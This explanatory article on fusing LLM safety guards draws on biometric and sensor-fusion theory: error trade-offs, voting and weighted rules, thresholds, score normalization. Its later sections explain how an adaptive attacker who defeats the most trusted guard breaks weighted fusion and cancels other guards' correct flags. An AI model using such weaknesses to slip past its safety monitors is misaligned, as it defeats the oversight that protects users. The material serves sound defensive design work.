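# What biometric and sensor fusion teach about combining language model safety classifiers

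## Biometric matchers, sensors and guards as detectors to be combined

A guard is a classifier that judges the text going into or coming out of a large language model and can block it. Every guard misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, so developers often run several and merge their outputs into one decision. Engineers working on biometrics and sensor networks met this problem long ago. Biometrics is the automatic recognition of people by their fingerprints, faces, voices and other traits. *Information technology — Biometrics — Multimodal and other multibiometric fusion* (2007), a technical report of the International Organization for Standardization, dates the first systems that combined several traits to the 1970s. Sensor networks merge the reports of radar, sonar or infrared detectors, originally for military surveillance. Both fields call the merging "fusion", and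 both have studied which combination rules work, under what conditions, and what happens when the detectors err together or someone tries to deceive them.

### What each detector takes in and puts out

A biometric matcher usually checks a person's claim about who they are. Jain, Ross and Prabhakar (2004), in *An Introduction to Biometric Recognition*, divide such a system into four modules. A sensor captures the trait. A feature extractor reduces the capture to a few distinctive measurements, such as the places where the ridges of a fingerprint end or split. A matcher compares those measurements with a template stored in the fourth module, a database, and outputs a matching score, typically a single number that rises with similarity. Two captures of the same finger almost never agree exactly, which is why the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) emphasizes that these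 systems measure similarity, not identity.

A detection sensor uses a local observation to choose between two hypotheses, that a signal is present or that there is only noise. In the networks that Viswanathan and Varshney review in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (1997), each sensor sends a condensed version of its data, sometimes a single bit, to a "fusion center" that makes the global decision. This uses less bandwidth than sending all the raw data to a central processor, but loses some accuracy.

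Guards are more varied. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It describes a guard as a function that examines the prompt, the response or the model's internal features and returns "allow" or "block". If the guard returns "block", the user sees a stock refusal. The guard can run before the model, alongside it during generation, or on the finished response. A jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past both the guard and the model's own trained tendency to refuse.

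Some guards are language models that generate a label. According to the evaluation settings in *DARWIN* (2026), Llama Guard 3 generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", while ShieldGemma's verdict comes from comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Anyone with access to a guard's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) can also recover a score behind a written label. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of the first token in the guard's answer. Other guards produce a score repeatedly, such as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which gives a probability of harm after every token of the response. It needs a further rule to turn these scores into a verdict, because a simple threshold is triggered by isolated spikes, and requiring a long run of high scores would always miss a harmful two-word answer.

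An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of the model it protects. It needs less compute than any other kind of guard, adding almost none, because the model computes those states anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, combines a probe with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the response together with the prompt because some responses look harmless on their own.

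### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Let s(x) be the score that a guard gives to an input x, with higher scores for more harmful inputs, and let τ be a threshold. The guard flags x when s(x) ≥ τ and admits it otherwise. It can go wrong in two ways:

- miss rate = P( s(x) < τ, given that x is harmful )
- false refusal rate = P( s(x) ≥ τ, given that x is harmless )

Raising the threshold τ lowers the false refusal rate and raises the miss rate. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible τ gives the trade-off curve, also called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing τ only moves a guard along this curve. Fusion is worthwhile when it produces a better curve, so a combined system with a lower miss rate but a higher false refusal rate may be no better than a single guard with a lower threshold.

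The best point on the curve depends on how much harm each error does. Police searching for a criminal's fingerprints will tolerate many false matches, as Jain and colleagues point out, whereas the operators of a high-security door care most about keeping impostors out. A common approach is to fix the rate of one error and minimize the other. Viswanathan and Varshney set a ceiling on false alarms and look for the rule with the fewest misses, a formulation named after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. In *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques*, a 2006 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ulery, Fellner and colleagues fixed the rate of accepted impostors at 1 in 10,000 and compared how many genuine users each technique turned away. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic fixed the other error. They set their thresholds so that each system refused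 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how well the systems resisted attack.

The rates have to be this small because harmless inputs vastly outnumber harmful ones. Jain and colleagues imagine an airport that checks 200,000 passengers a day against a list of 100 wanted criminals. If the matcher wrongly matches only 0.001% of pairs, the airport gets about 200 false alarms a day. Similarly, a chatbot service that receives ten million harmless requests a day and has a false refusal rate of 0.1% refuses 10,000 of them. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes justified flags, so false refusals made up at most 0.05% of queries.

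### Why designers use several

The main reason to combine biometric traits is accuracy. NIST reported that fusing one fingerprint with a face image cut false rejections by 64–85% with the rate of accepted impostors held at 0.0001. Perhaps 4% of people have fingerprints too poor to scan easily, and a second trait lets them use the system. Ross's *An Introduction to Multibiometrics* (2007) adds that combined systems tolerate noise and broken equipment, and suggests that an impostor would find it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to fake several traits at once. Researchers later tested that suggestion directly, and the results are highly relevant to guards.

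Sensor designers have a geographical reason as well. Coverage areas may overlap only partly, so one radar picks up a return that another cannot.

One reason to combine guards is to divide the work. Anthropic runs separate classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 models for different categories, including biology and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), and can block a request before or after the model begins to respond. Combining guards can also save compute, since a guard that needs little can screen traffic for one that needs more. But when several guards cover the same harm, the case for running all of them depends on how much their failures overlap. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) states that a stack of safeguards needs members that fail on different inputs.

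### Levels of fusion

Designers can merge information at four main points on the way from raw input to verdict. The biometric literature supplies the names, and guards have at least rough counterparts for each:

- Sensor level: the system merges raw captures before analyzing them, for instance by stitching several views of a face into one image. An exchange classifier does something similar when it reads prompt and response as one document.
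- Feature level: the system joins the extracted measurements into one longer list. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues does this with internal states from every layer of the model, and it performed worse with fewer layers.
- Score level: each detector produces its own score, and a formula combines the scores before any threshold applies to the result. Anthropic's final system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the external classifier's, with both scores on a log-odds scale.
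- Decision level: each detector applies its own threshold, and the rule sees only yes or no. Majority voting works at this level.

(Systems that search a whole database for a match can also combine ranked lists of candidates. Guards have no use for this.)

Jain and colleagues report a general belief that earlier fusion works better, because each step toward a verdict discards information. Cunningham and colleagues provide weak evidence that this holds for guards. They compared an exchange classifier, which judges prompt and response together, with an older pair of guards that judged them separately. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the pair, so the exchange classifier's rate was less than half the pair's. Chance could explain the difference, since the lower rate rests on only two vulnerabilities. The exchange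 classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

The outputs available from a detector often determine the level at which it can be combined with others. Singh, Singh and Ross (2019), in *A comprehensive overview of biometric fusion*, say score-level fusion is popular because commercial matchers readily provide scores but seldom features. If a matcher outputs only a decision, only decision-level fusion is possible. The same is true of guards such as the prompted language models that Kramár and colleagues used as classifiers, which return a decision but no score. Ulery and colleagues nevertheless found decision-level fusion highly effective, contrary to a common claim, though not quite as good as score-level fusion.

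### Parallel and serial arrangements

In a parallel arrangement, every detector examines the input and a fusion rule combines the results. In a serial one, each detector's output affects what happens next. Larger networks can form trees. Kramár and colleagues built a serial system with two thresholds on a probe. Inputs that score at or below the lower threshold pass, inputs that reach the upper one count as attacks, and a language model that takes more compute than the probe classifies the rest. Anthropic's final system sends about 5.5% of traffic from the probe to its second stage.

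The order in which guards run does not determine how their decisions are combined. If a prompt guard and a response guard can each block an exchange, one flag is enough to stop it. If the first guard can only refer suspicious cases to the second, the second can still let them through.

### One vocabulary for three fields

The three literatures use different words for much the same things, and sometimes the same word for opposite things.

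| Biometrics | Sensor networks | Guards |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | Noise alone | Harmless prompt |
| Zero-effort impostor (presents their own traits, fakes nothing) | Signal present | Plainly worded harmful prompt |
| Spoof, or presentation attack (a faked trait) | Jammed or falsified signal | Adversarially written prompt |
| Accept | Decide "no signal" | Admit |
| Reject | Raise an alarm | Flag |
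| False acceptance rate (FAR) | Miss probability | Miss rate |
| False rejection rate (FRR) | False alarm probability | False refusal rate |
| Spoof false acceptance rate (SFAR) | No standard term | Miss rate on adversarially written prompts |
| AND rule | OR rule | Any-flag rule |
| OR rule | AND rule | All-flag rule |

A miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmful inputs were tested. Biometric testers usually measure the FAR with zero-effort impostors, people who simply present their own finger against someone else's name. The SFAR, the share of spoofing attempts that the fused system accepts, is measured separately and can be far higher. Guard evaluations often do not separate the two. For example, the "pass guardrail rate" that Wang and colleagues use is the share of jailbreak attempts that a guard lets by, so it is closer to an SFAR, although it looks like a FAR. Adaptive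 attackers, who study the defence in place and design inputs against it, are a harder test still, and a fixed collection of old attacks does not represent them.

### Why "AND" means "block if any guard flags"

The last two rows of the table cause the most confusion. In biometrics, AND and OR combine acceptances. Daugman states in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* that a person must pass both tests under the AND rule and at least one under the OR rule. People who work on guards usually think in terms of flags, so the biometric AND rule is their OR rule, and vice versa.

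Take a door with a fingerprint matcher and a face matcher. An impostor gets past the fingerprint matcher, but the face matcher rejects them. Under the biometric AND rule the door stays shut, because one of the two required acceptances is missing. Put differently, one rejection was enough. Now replace the matchers with two guards, of which the first admits a prompt and the second flags it. The same rule blocks the prompt:

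| Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Any-flag rule (biometric AND) | All-flag rule (biometric OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits | Admits | Admit | Admit |
| Admits | Flags | Block | Admit |
| Flags | Admits | Block | Admit |
| Flags | Flags | Block | Block |

Sensor engineers apply "AND" and "OR" to alarms, while biometric engineers apply them to acceptances, so the sensor OR rule is the biometric AND rule. The two are equivalent by one of De Morgan's laws, since "not (both accept)" means the same as "at least one rejects". The names "any-flag" and "all-flag" avoid this confusion because they describe what it takes to block an input. The any-flag rule produces fewer misses but more false refusals than the all-flag rule.

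### Where the settings differ

A fingerprint and a face are separate physical traits, usually captured by separate sensors, whereas two prompt guards process the same text. In the biometric classification, the two guards form a "multialgorithmic" system, which applies several algorithms to one sample. Jain and colleagues expected a smaller gain from such systems than from combining several traits, because the measurements are strongly correlated. A response guard processes a different text, and a probe processes internal states, but the attacker's prompt influences both.

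Fake biometrics also take more effort to make than rewritten prompts. Making an artificial finger was possible but cumbersome in 2004, and according to Jain and colleagues it needed the cooperation of the person being copied. Ross mentions gelatine and play-doh as materials, so the difficulty lay mostly in getting the ridge pattern. Changing a prompt and trying again takes almost no effort. Testers hired to break Anthropic's final system made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly 114 an hour, and found one serious vulnerability. However, disguising a prompt can make the protected model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to a set of hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They took the gap between those two results as a warning that attackers could find disguises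 that reduce accuracy less.

The last difference is in what counts as an error. Whether the person at the door is the one who enrolled is a matter of fact. A guard's verdict is judged against a policy, and people dispute the policy. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately conservative checks that it said would sometimes catch benign technical work. Fortune (2026) reported that open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected to the model's restrictions on frontier AI development, and the company apologized and made those safeguards visible to users. In August, Anthropic described its work on narrowing the biology classifier, which had started out very broad. It defined a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope. By that definition, a guard with a broad scope can block a student's harmless question about lab methods without making an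 error, and two guards that disagree about the question may both be applying their own policies correctly.

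## Combining yes-or-no verdicts: AND, OR, vote counts and weighted votes

The simplest fusion rules use only the guards' verdicts. If the guards are conditionally independent, the system's error rates follow from the guards' own. Conditional independence means that, among harmful inputs, whether one guard misses has no bearing on whether another does, and that the same holds for false refusals among harmless inputs. The formulas below assume this unless the text says otherwise. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the guards' miss rates and f₁, f₂ and so on their false refusal rates.

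### Two guards, two rules

The any-flag rule misses a harmful input only when every guard misses it, and the all-flag rule refuses a harmless one only when every guard does. Independent probabilities multiply, so for n guards:

- any-flag miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ
- any-flag false refusal rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)
- all-flag miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) … (1 − mₙ)
- all-flag false refusal rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

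If two guards each miss 10% of harmful inputs and refuse 2% of harmless ones, the any-flag rule cuts misses to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and raises false refusals to 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. The all-flag rule raises misses to 1 − 0.9² = 19% and cuts false refusals to 0.02² = 0.04%.

Whether the pair does better than a single guard with a different threshold depends on the guard's trade-off curve. Suppose its scores follow one bell curve for harmless inputs and another of the same width for harmful ones, as in a worked example in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987). If a single guard's threshold were lowered until it refused 3.96% of harmless inputs, it would still miss about 5.7% of harmful ones, while the pair would miss 1%. If the threshold were raised until the guard refused only 0.04% of harmless inputs, it would miss about half of the harmful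 ones, while the pair would miss 19%.

According to *Submodularity and Optimality of Fusion Rules in Balanced Binary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2012), these two rules are the only meaningful ways to merge two verdicts from equally good detectors. Which rule makes fewer errors depends on which error the detectors make more often. For two identical guards, the any-flag rule lowers the sum of the two error rates by (m − f)(1 − m − f), and the all-flag rule raises it by the same amount. Guards that miss more than they wrongly refuse therefore do better with the any-flag rule, at least when harmful and harmless inputs are equally common and both errors are equally bad. In the example, the any-flag rule lowers the sum from 12% to 4.96%, and the all-flag rule raises it to 19.04%.

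The single guard's rates, 10% and 2%, lie exactly halfway between those of the two rules. A designer who wants the pair to refuse 2% of harmless inputs, and cannot change the thresholds, can do no better than toss a coin whenever the guards disagree. The pair then misses 10% of harmful inputs, the same as one guard. Thomopoulos and colleagues proved that two detectors with the same error rates never beat one when their thresholds are fixed, but that three or more can. Two guards do help if the designer can move the thresholds. Under the bell-curve assumption, two guards that each refuse about 1% of harmless inputs would together refuse 2% under the any-flag rule and miss only 2.4% of harmful ones.

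### Counting votes

With three guards, a majority vote becomes possible. The general rule, k-of-n, blocks an input if at least k of the n guards flag it. For identical guards the number of flags follows a binomial distribution, which gives:

- k-of-n miss rate = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) (1 − m)^j m^(n − j)
- k-of-n false refusal rate = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) f^j (1 − f)^(n − j)

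Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j guards out of n. Setting k = 1 gives the any-flag rule and k = n the all-flag rule. For three guards with the same rates as before:

| Rule | Miss rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 10% | 2% |
| 1 of 3 (any-flag) | 0.1% | 5.88% |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 (all-flag) | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

The majority vote improves on the single guard in both columns, because either kind of error requires two guards to be wrong on the same input. Thomopoulos and colleagues give a similar example with four sensors, each with a 5% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate. If the system raises an alarm when at least two sensors do, the miss rate falls to 0.05% and the false alarm rate to 1.4%.

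They also calculated how much accuracy is lost when sensors send only verdicts. A fusion center with the raw data could achieve 0.1% false alarms and 0.02% misses. If each sensor adds one bit marking its verdict as confident or not, the false alarm rate is 0.13% at the same miss rate, which recovers nearly all of the loss. Guards that output a score could easily supply such a bit.

Viswanathan and Varshney explain that when the sensors are identical and use the same threshold, no other rule based on their verdicts beats k-of-n, so the designer only has to choose k. They add that the any-flag and all-flag rules are both suboptimal when there are many sensors.

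Merging verdicts in stages wastes information. Zhang and colleagues consider sensors whose verdicts are merged in pairs, stage by stage, into a single verdict. Suppose eight guards each miss 30% of harmful inputs and refuse 20% of harmless ones. Choosing the better of the all-flag and any-flag rules at each stage gives a final miss rate and false refusal rate that add up to 27.2%. The best sequence, which uses the all-flag rule once and then the any-flag rule twice, lowers the total to 21.8%. Counting all eight verdicts at once and blocking on four or more flags lowers it to 11.4%. A developer who buys several products that each merge their own guards internally can only combine them in stages.

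### How false refusals add up

Developers who worry about misses tend to prefer the any-flag rule, but every added guard increases the share of harmless inputs refused. If seven guards each refuse 1% of harmless inputs and their errors are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8%.

To hold the total false refusal rate under the any-flag rule to 1%, each of the seven guards can refuse at most 1 − 0.99^(1/7), or about 0.14%, of harmless inputs if their errors are independent. Nearly the same limit works without independence, because the total can never exceed the sum of the guards' rates. Seven guards at one seventh of 1% each therefore stay within 1% however their errors are related. If the guards tend to refuse the same harmless inputs, the total is lower.

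Under this budget, each guard misses more harmful inputs. On the bell-curve assumption, a guard that misses 10% of them at a false refusal rate of 1% would miss about 27% at 0.14%. If the seven guards err independently, all seven would miss the same harmful input only about once in 11,000 times. But if they all miss the same inputs, the system misses 27%, and one guard at the original threshold would have worked better.

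### Adding a weak detector to a strong one

Combining a strong test with a weak one makes one error rate better than the strong test's and the other worse than even the weak test's. There is therefore some truth in both of the conflicting intuitions that Daugman starts from. One is that more information can only help. The other is that combining the tests averages them, so the result must be worse than the strong test alone.

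In his example, a weak biometric makes each kind of error 1 time in 100 and a strong one 1 time in 1,000. Suppose 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users try to get in. The weak test alone makes 2,000 errors and the strong one 200. If users must pass both tests (any-flag), the system accepts 1 impostor and turns away 1,099 genuine users. If passing either one is enough (all-flag), it accepts 1,099 impostors and turns away 1 genuine user. Both rules make 1,100 errors, 5.5 times as many as the strong test alone. The article *Read two biometrics, get worse results* used this argument against the UK Home Office, which was arguing for multiple biometrics at the time.

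Counting errors this way treats both kinds as equally bad. Compared with the strong test alone, the any-flag rule prevents 99 false acceptances but adds 999 false rejections. This is worthwhile if a false acceptance does more than about ten times the harm of a false rejection, although lowering the strong test's own threshold might prevent as many false acceptances with fewer added false rejections.

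A more general reply is that the example keeps both tests at the thresholds they used alone, where each made its two errors equally often. Daugman makes this point himself. He says the any-flag rule can beat the strong test alone only if the weak test's false rejection rate is less than twice the strong test's error rate, or 0.2% in the example. Meeting that limit is not enough. If the strong test's threshold stays where it is, the formulas give a stricter limit of roughly 0.1% × (1 − m), where m is the weak test's miss rate. Suppose the designer makes the weak test so lenient that it rejects only 0.05% of genuine users and misses 30% of impostors. The pair then accepts 30 impostors and rejects 150 genuine users, for a total of 180 errors compared with the strong test's 200.

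The case for resetting thresholds is simple when two tests are equally strong. Daugman's iris recognition system compares two codes bit by bit. He writes that when a person must match on both eyes, the system can accept a match with as many as 38% of the bits disagreeing, which turns away far fewer genuine users while keeping false acceptances extremely rare.

Ulery and colleagues tested both rules on real fingerprint and face scores, after setting the matchers to a common threshold. At a rate of 1 accepted impostor in 10,000, requiring both matches performed consistently well, while requiring only one was not effective. Requiring both allows much more lenient thresholds. To reach that rate, two independent matchers can each accept 1 impostor in 100 if both must match, but no more than about 1 in 20,000 if only one must.

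The other reply to Daugman is that a designer doesn't have to count the two tests equally. Using only the strong test is also a fusion rule, so the best rule for the pair can't be worse than the strong test alone. The harm in the example comes from the choice of rule, and choosing a better one requires some way to work out how much each verdict should count.

### Weighted votes: the Chair–Varshney rule

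Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked this out for detectors whose thresholds are already fixed. The derivation starts from the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a verdict is for a harmful input divided by how probable it is for a harmless one. For guard i:

- a flag has the likelihood ratio (1 − mᵢ) / fᵢ
- an admission has the likelihood ratio mᵢ / (1 − fᵢ)

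Under conditional independence, the likelihood ratio of the whole set of verdicts is the product of the individual ones. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying this product by the odds that an input is harmful before any guard has examined it gives the odds afterwards. Let p be the share of traffic that is harmful. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

product of likelihood ratios > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss].

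Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each verdict contributes a fixed weight, positive for a flag and negative for an admission. The system adds the weights and blocks if the total exceeds the logarithm of the right-hand side. For identical guards, the total depends only on the number of flags, so the rule reduces to k-of-n.

Take three guards of unequal quality, with weights in natural logarithms:

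| Guard | Miss rate | False refusal rate | Weight of a flag | Weight of an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | +4.55 | −2.99 |
| B | 20% | 2% | +3.69 | −1.59 |
| C | 30% | 10% | +1.95 | −1.10 |

A flag from A makes harm 95 times as likely relative to harmlessness, while a flag from C makes it only 7 times as likely, mostly because C flags so many harmless inputs. Each guard's flag weighs more than its admission, since all three refuse harmless inputs less often than they miss harmful ones. Three verdicts can combine in eight ways:

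| Guards that flag | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 26,600 |
| A and B | 1,267 |
| A and C | 136 |
| B and C | 14.1 |
| A only | 6.5 |
| B only | 0.67 |
| C only | 0.072 |
| None | 0.0034 |

The optimal rule draws a line across this table and blocks everything above it. Where the line falls depends on the share of harmful traffic. If both errors cost the same:

| Harmful share of traffic | Ratio needed to block | Resulting rule | Miss rate | False refusal rate |
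|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | A flags, or both B and C do | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 9 | Any two flag | 7.9% | 0.32% |
| 1% | 99 | A and at least one other flag | 10.7% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 999 | A and B flag | 24% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | All three flag | 46.8% | 0.002% |

So the best rule for the same three guards is a majority vote in one setting and the all-flag rule in another. If only 1 input in 100,000 is harmful, the optimal rule never blocks anything, because even an input that all three guards flag is more likely to be harmless than harmful.

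That conclusion looks absurd for a guard against, say, help with weapons, because it assumes that a miss and a false refusal are equally bad. If a miss is as bad as 100 false refusals, the required ratio drops by a factor of 100, and a service with 0.1% harmful traffic goes back to blocking on any two flags. The any-flag rule is right only when the required ratio is below 0.072. A developer who adopts it for guards like these, with 1% harmful traffic, is implicitly judging a miss to be more than about 1,370 times as bad as a false refusal. The rule would refuse 12.7% of harmless inputs, mainly because of guard C.

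Unweighted votes can be worse than no fusion. When half the traffic is harmful, the majority vote gets 4.1% of all inputs wrong, compared with 3% for guard A alone and 1.7% for the weighted rule. In Daugman's example, a verdict from the strong test has a weight of 6.9, whether it accepts or rejects the user, and a verdict from the weak test has a weight of 4.6. With equal numbers of impostors and genuine users, the weak test can therefore never outweigh the strong one, so the optimal rule follows the strong test and makes 200 errors.

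All this requires knowing each detector's error rates, which are often unknown. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a way to estimate them during operation. The method counts how often each detector agrees with the combined verdict of all the others, and sorts those combined verdicts into reliable and unreliable ones. It can misjudge guards when most of them miss some kind of harmful input. The combined verdict is then wrong, and a guard that correctly flags such inputs appears to be making false refusals.

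The rule also requires the guards' verdicts to be independent, because it would count the same evidence twice if two guards always agreed. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the rule to correlated verdicts, and the extended rule reduces to Chair and Varshney's when the correlations are zero.

### Setting the thresholds together

Chair and Varshney treated each detector's decision rule as fixed. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, had already examined how detectors should decide when they work as a team. If their observations are conditionally independent, the best policy for each detector is to compare the likelihood ratio of its observation with a threshold. The thresholds are hard to find because each one depends on the others.

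Two guards under the any-flag rule show why. Guard 1's verdict makes a difference only when guard 2 admits the input, since otherwise the system blocks it anyway. Guard 2's admission is itself evidence that the input is harmless, so guard 1 needs stronger evidence of harm than if it were working alone. If c is the likelihood ratio at which a lone guard should flag, guard 1 should flag when

likelihood ratio of guard 1's observation > c × (1 − f₂) / m₂.

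If guard 2 misses 10% and refuses 2%, the last factor is 9.8. Under the all-flag rule, guard 1's verdict matters only when guard 2 has flagged, and the factor becomes f₂ / (1 − m₂), or 1/45. Guard 1 should therefore be far stricter under the all-flag rule. But guard 2's error rates depend on its threshold, which in turn depends on guard 1's error rates, so the two equations have to be solved together.

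Designers usually adjust one threshold at a time until no single change helps, but changing two at once can still bring an improvement. Designers also have to choose the fusion rule. Even counting only rules under which an extra flag never turns a block into an admission, Viswanathan and Varshney find 168 candidates for four sensors and 7,581 for five.

It seems natural that identical sensors should have identical thresholds, but this is not always true. Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*, work through a small counterexample based on one by John Tsitsiklis. In terms of guards, suppose that each of two identical guards rates an input low, middle or high. Harmless inputs are rated low 80% of the time, middle 20% and high never, while harmful inputs get each rating a third of the time. Half of the inputs are harmful, and the guards' ratings are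 independent given the type of input. A strict guard flags middle and high ratings, and a lenient one flags only high ratings. With the best fusion rule in each case, which here is any-flag, the results are:

| Settings | Miss rate | False refusal rate | Share of all inputs judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 11.1% | 36% | 23.6% |
| Both lenient | 44.4% | 0% | 22.2% |
| One of each | 22.2% | 20% | 21.1% |

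Making one of two lenient guards strict is worthwhile because it halves the misses, although it adds 20 percentage points of false refusals. Making the second guard strict too would remove only 11 more points of misses and add another 16 points of false refusals.

The gain from different thresholds is small here, and it tends to disappear in large networks. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that, with two hypotheses and yes-or-no verdicts, giving identical sensors the same threshold is optimal as their number grows without limit. Viswanathan and Varshney report that using the same threshold often sacrifices little or no performance in smaller networks too, which is why many designers assume it. A stack of guards is usually small and its members differ, so a shared threshold is less useful there.

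Without conditional independence the problem becomes much harder. In the inequality above, f₂ and m₂ are constants because guard 1's observation gives no further information about guard 2. If the guards are dependent, f₂ and m₂ have to be replaced by guard 2's error rates given guard 1's observation, so the threshold changes from input to input. Guard 1 should flag on slight evidence where guard 2 usually misses harmful inputs, and it can pass quite suspicious inputs where guard 2 is reliable. A single threshold on guard 1's likelihood ratio can't express such a policy, and Sanjari and colleagues note that no finite set of parameters is known to cover all the candidate policies. Even when each sensor has only finitely many possible observations, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

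*Distributed Detection Fusion via Monte Carlo Importance Sampling* (Rao, Shen and colleagues, 2018) presents an approximate method that replaces a full grid of possible observations with random samples. With seven sensors and 100 points each, a round of the older method takes 700 trillion evaluations, while a round of the new one takes 700. When the fusion rule is fixed as AND or OR, the paper also gives a formula for the solution to the approximated problem. However, the method assumes that the joint probability distribution of the sensors' observations is known. For guards, a developer would have to estimate this distribution by running all the guards on the same labelled prompts, and the estimate would describe only prompts like those.

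### When an attacker changes the miss rates

An adaptive attacker leaves the false refusal rates alone, because other people's harmless requests stay the same, but can make the measured miss rates badly wrong. Return to guards A, B and C, and suppose that an attacker has found a way of writing prompts that raises A's miss rate from 5% to 90% without affecting B or C:

| Rule | Miss rate as measured | Miss rate under attack | False refusal rate |
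|---|---|---|---|
| Any guard flags | 0.3% | 5.4% | 12.7% |
| A flags, or both B and C do | 2.2% | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Any two flag | 7.9% | 40.2% | 0.32% |
| A and at least one other flag | 10.7% | 90.6% | 0.12% |
| A and B flag | 24% | 92% | 0.02% |
| All three flag | 46.8% | 94.4% | 0.002% |

Rules that can block only with A's vote fail almost completely, even though two of the three guards work as well as before. The weighted vote relied on A because A was the best guard, and that reliance made A the most valuable target.

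The outdated weights also let an attacker who fools A cancel a correct flag from B. When A admits a prompt, the rule counts this as strong evidence that the prompt is harmless, with a weight of −2.99. The correct weight for the attacker's prompts is about −0.10, because A now admits nearly everything. Suppose that half the traffic is harmful and only B flags a prompt. The outdated weights add up to 3.69 − 2.99 − 1.10 = −0.40, so the system admits the prompt, whereas the correct weights add up to about +2.5 and would block it.

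Re-estimating the weights from known attacks helps against those attacks, but the attacker can then target B. The operator also can't tell which prompts come from the attacker, so a single set of weights must work for both plainly worded and adversarially written prompts.

Some bounds hold even if the guards' errors aren't independent and their estimated miss rates are inaccurate. Under the any-flag rule, the system's miss rate on any set of inputs is never higher than its best guard's, so in the example it can't exceed B's 20%. Under the all-flag rule, the system's miss rate is never lower than its worst guard's. The any-flag rule's false refusal rate never exceeds the sum of the guards' false refusal rates. These bounds still hold during an attack, although the first is only useful if at least one guard still works.

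The more precise results, including the product formulas, the binomial sums and the Chair–Varshney weights, assume conditional independence and error rates that stay as measured. False refusal rates can roughly meet the second condition, since an operator can keep measuring them on ordinary traffic, but miss rates do not meet it once an attacker adapts. There is also no good reason to assume independence between guards that read the same prompt, especially when an attacker wrote it to get past all of them.

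## Combining scores: sum, product, minimum, likelihood ratio and trained rules

A verdict records whether a score passed a threshold, but not how far the score was from it. Suppose that 1% of traffic is harmful and that both errors are equally bad, so that blocking requires a likelihood ratio above 99. Two guards with conditionally independent scores each give a prompt a score that is 50 times as common among harmful inputs as among harmless ones. The chance of harm given either score alone is 34%, so each guard admits the prompt. Together the scores have a likelihood ratio of 50 × 50 = 2,500, which raises the chance of harm to 96%, so a system that combines the scores would block the prompt.

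Suppose a second prompt gets two scores that are each 50 times as common among harmless inputs as among harmful ones. Its chance of harm is about 1 in 250,000, yet both guards again admit it. A rule that receives only verdicts must treat the two prompts alike. Lower thresholds would separate them, but some other prompt would then have two scores just below the new thresholds. Score-level fusion avoids this because it applies a threshold only to the combined score.

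### Putting scores on one scale

Adding raw scores rarely makes sense. If one guard's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from −10 to 10, the second guard decides nearly everything. Normalization converts scores to a common scale, using statistics from a sample of past scores. Damer, Opel and Shahverdyan, in *An Overview on Multi-biometric Score-level Fusion*, list the usual methods. For a raw score s, they include:

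- min–max: (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest), which maps the sample onto the range from 0 to 1
- z-score: (s − mean) / standard deviation
- median and MAD: (s − median) / MAD, where MAD is the median distance from the median
- tanh: ½ [tanh(0.01 (s − μ) / σ) + 1], where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation estimated so that extreme scores count for little

None of these affects how a single guard ranks its inputs, but the first three act as weights in a sum. For example, dividing a guard's scores by 4 instead of 2 halves its influence on the total.

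One outlier in the sample can therefore change how much a guard affects the combined score. Suppose a guard's scores on 1,000 prompts range from −10 to 10, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. If a garbled prompt that scores 190 is added, the min–max value for a score of 8 drops from 0.90 to 0.09 and its z-score drops from 2.7 to 1.2, while the median and MAD of the sample hardly change.

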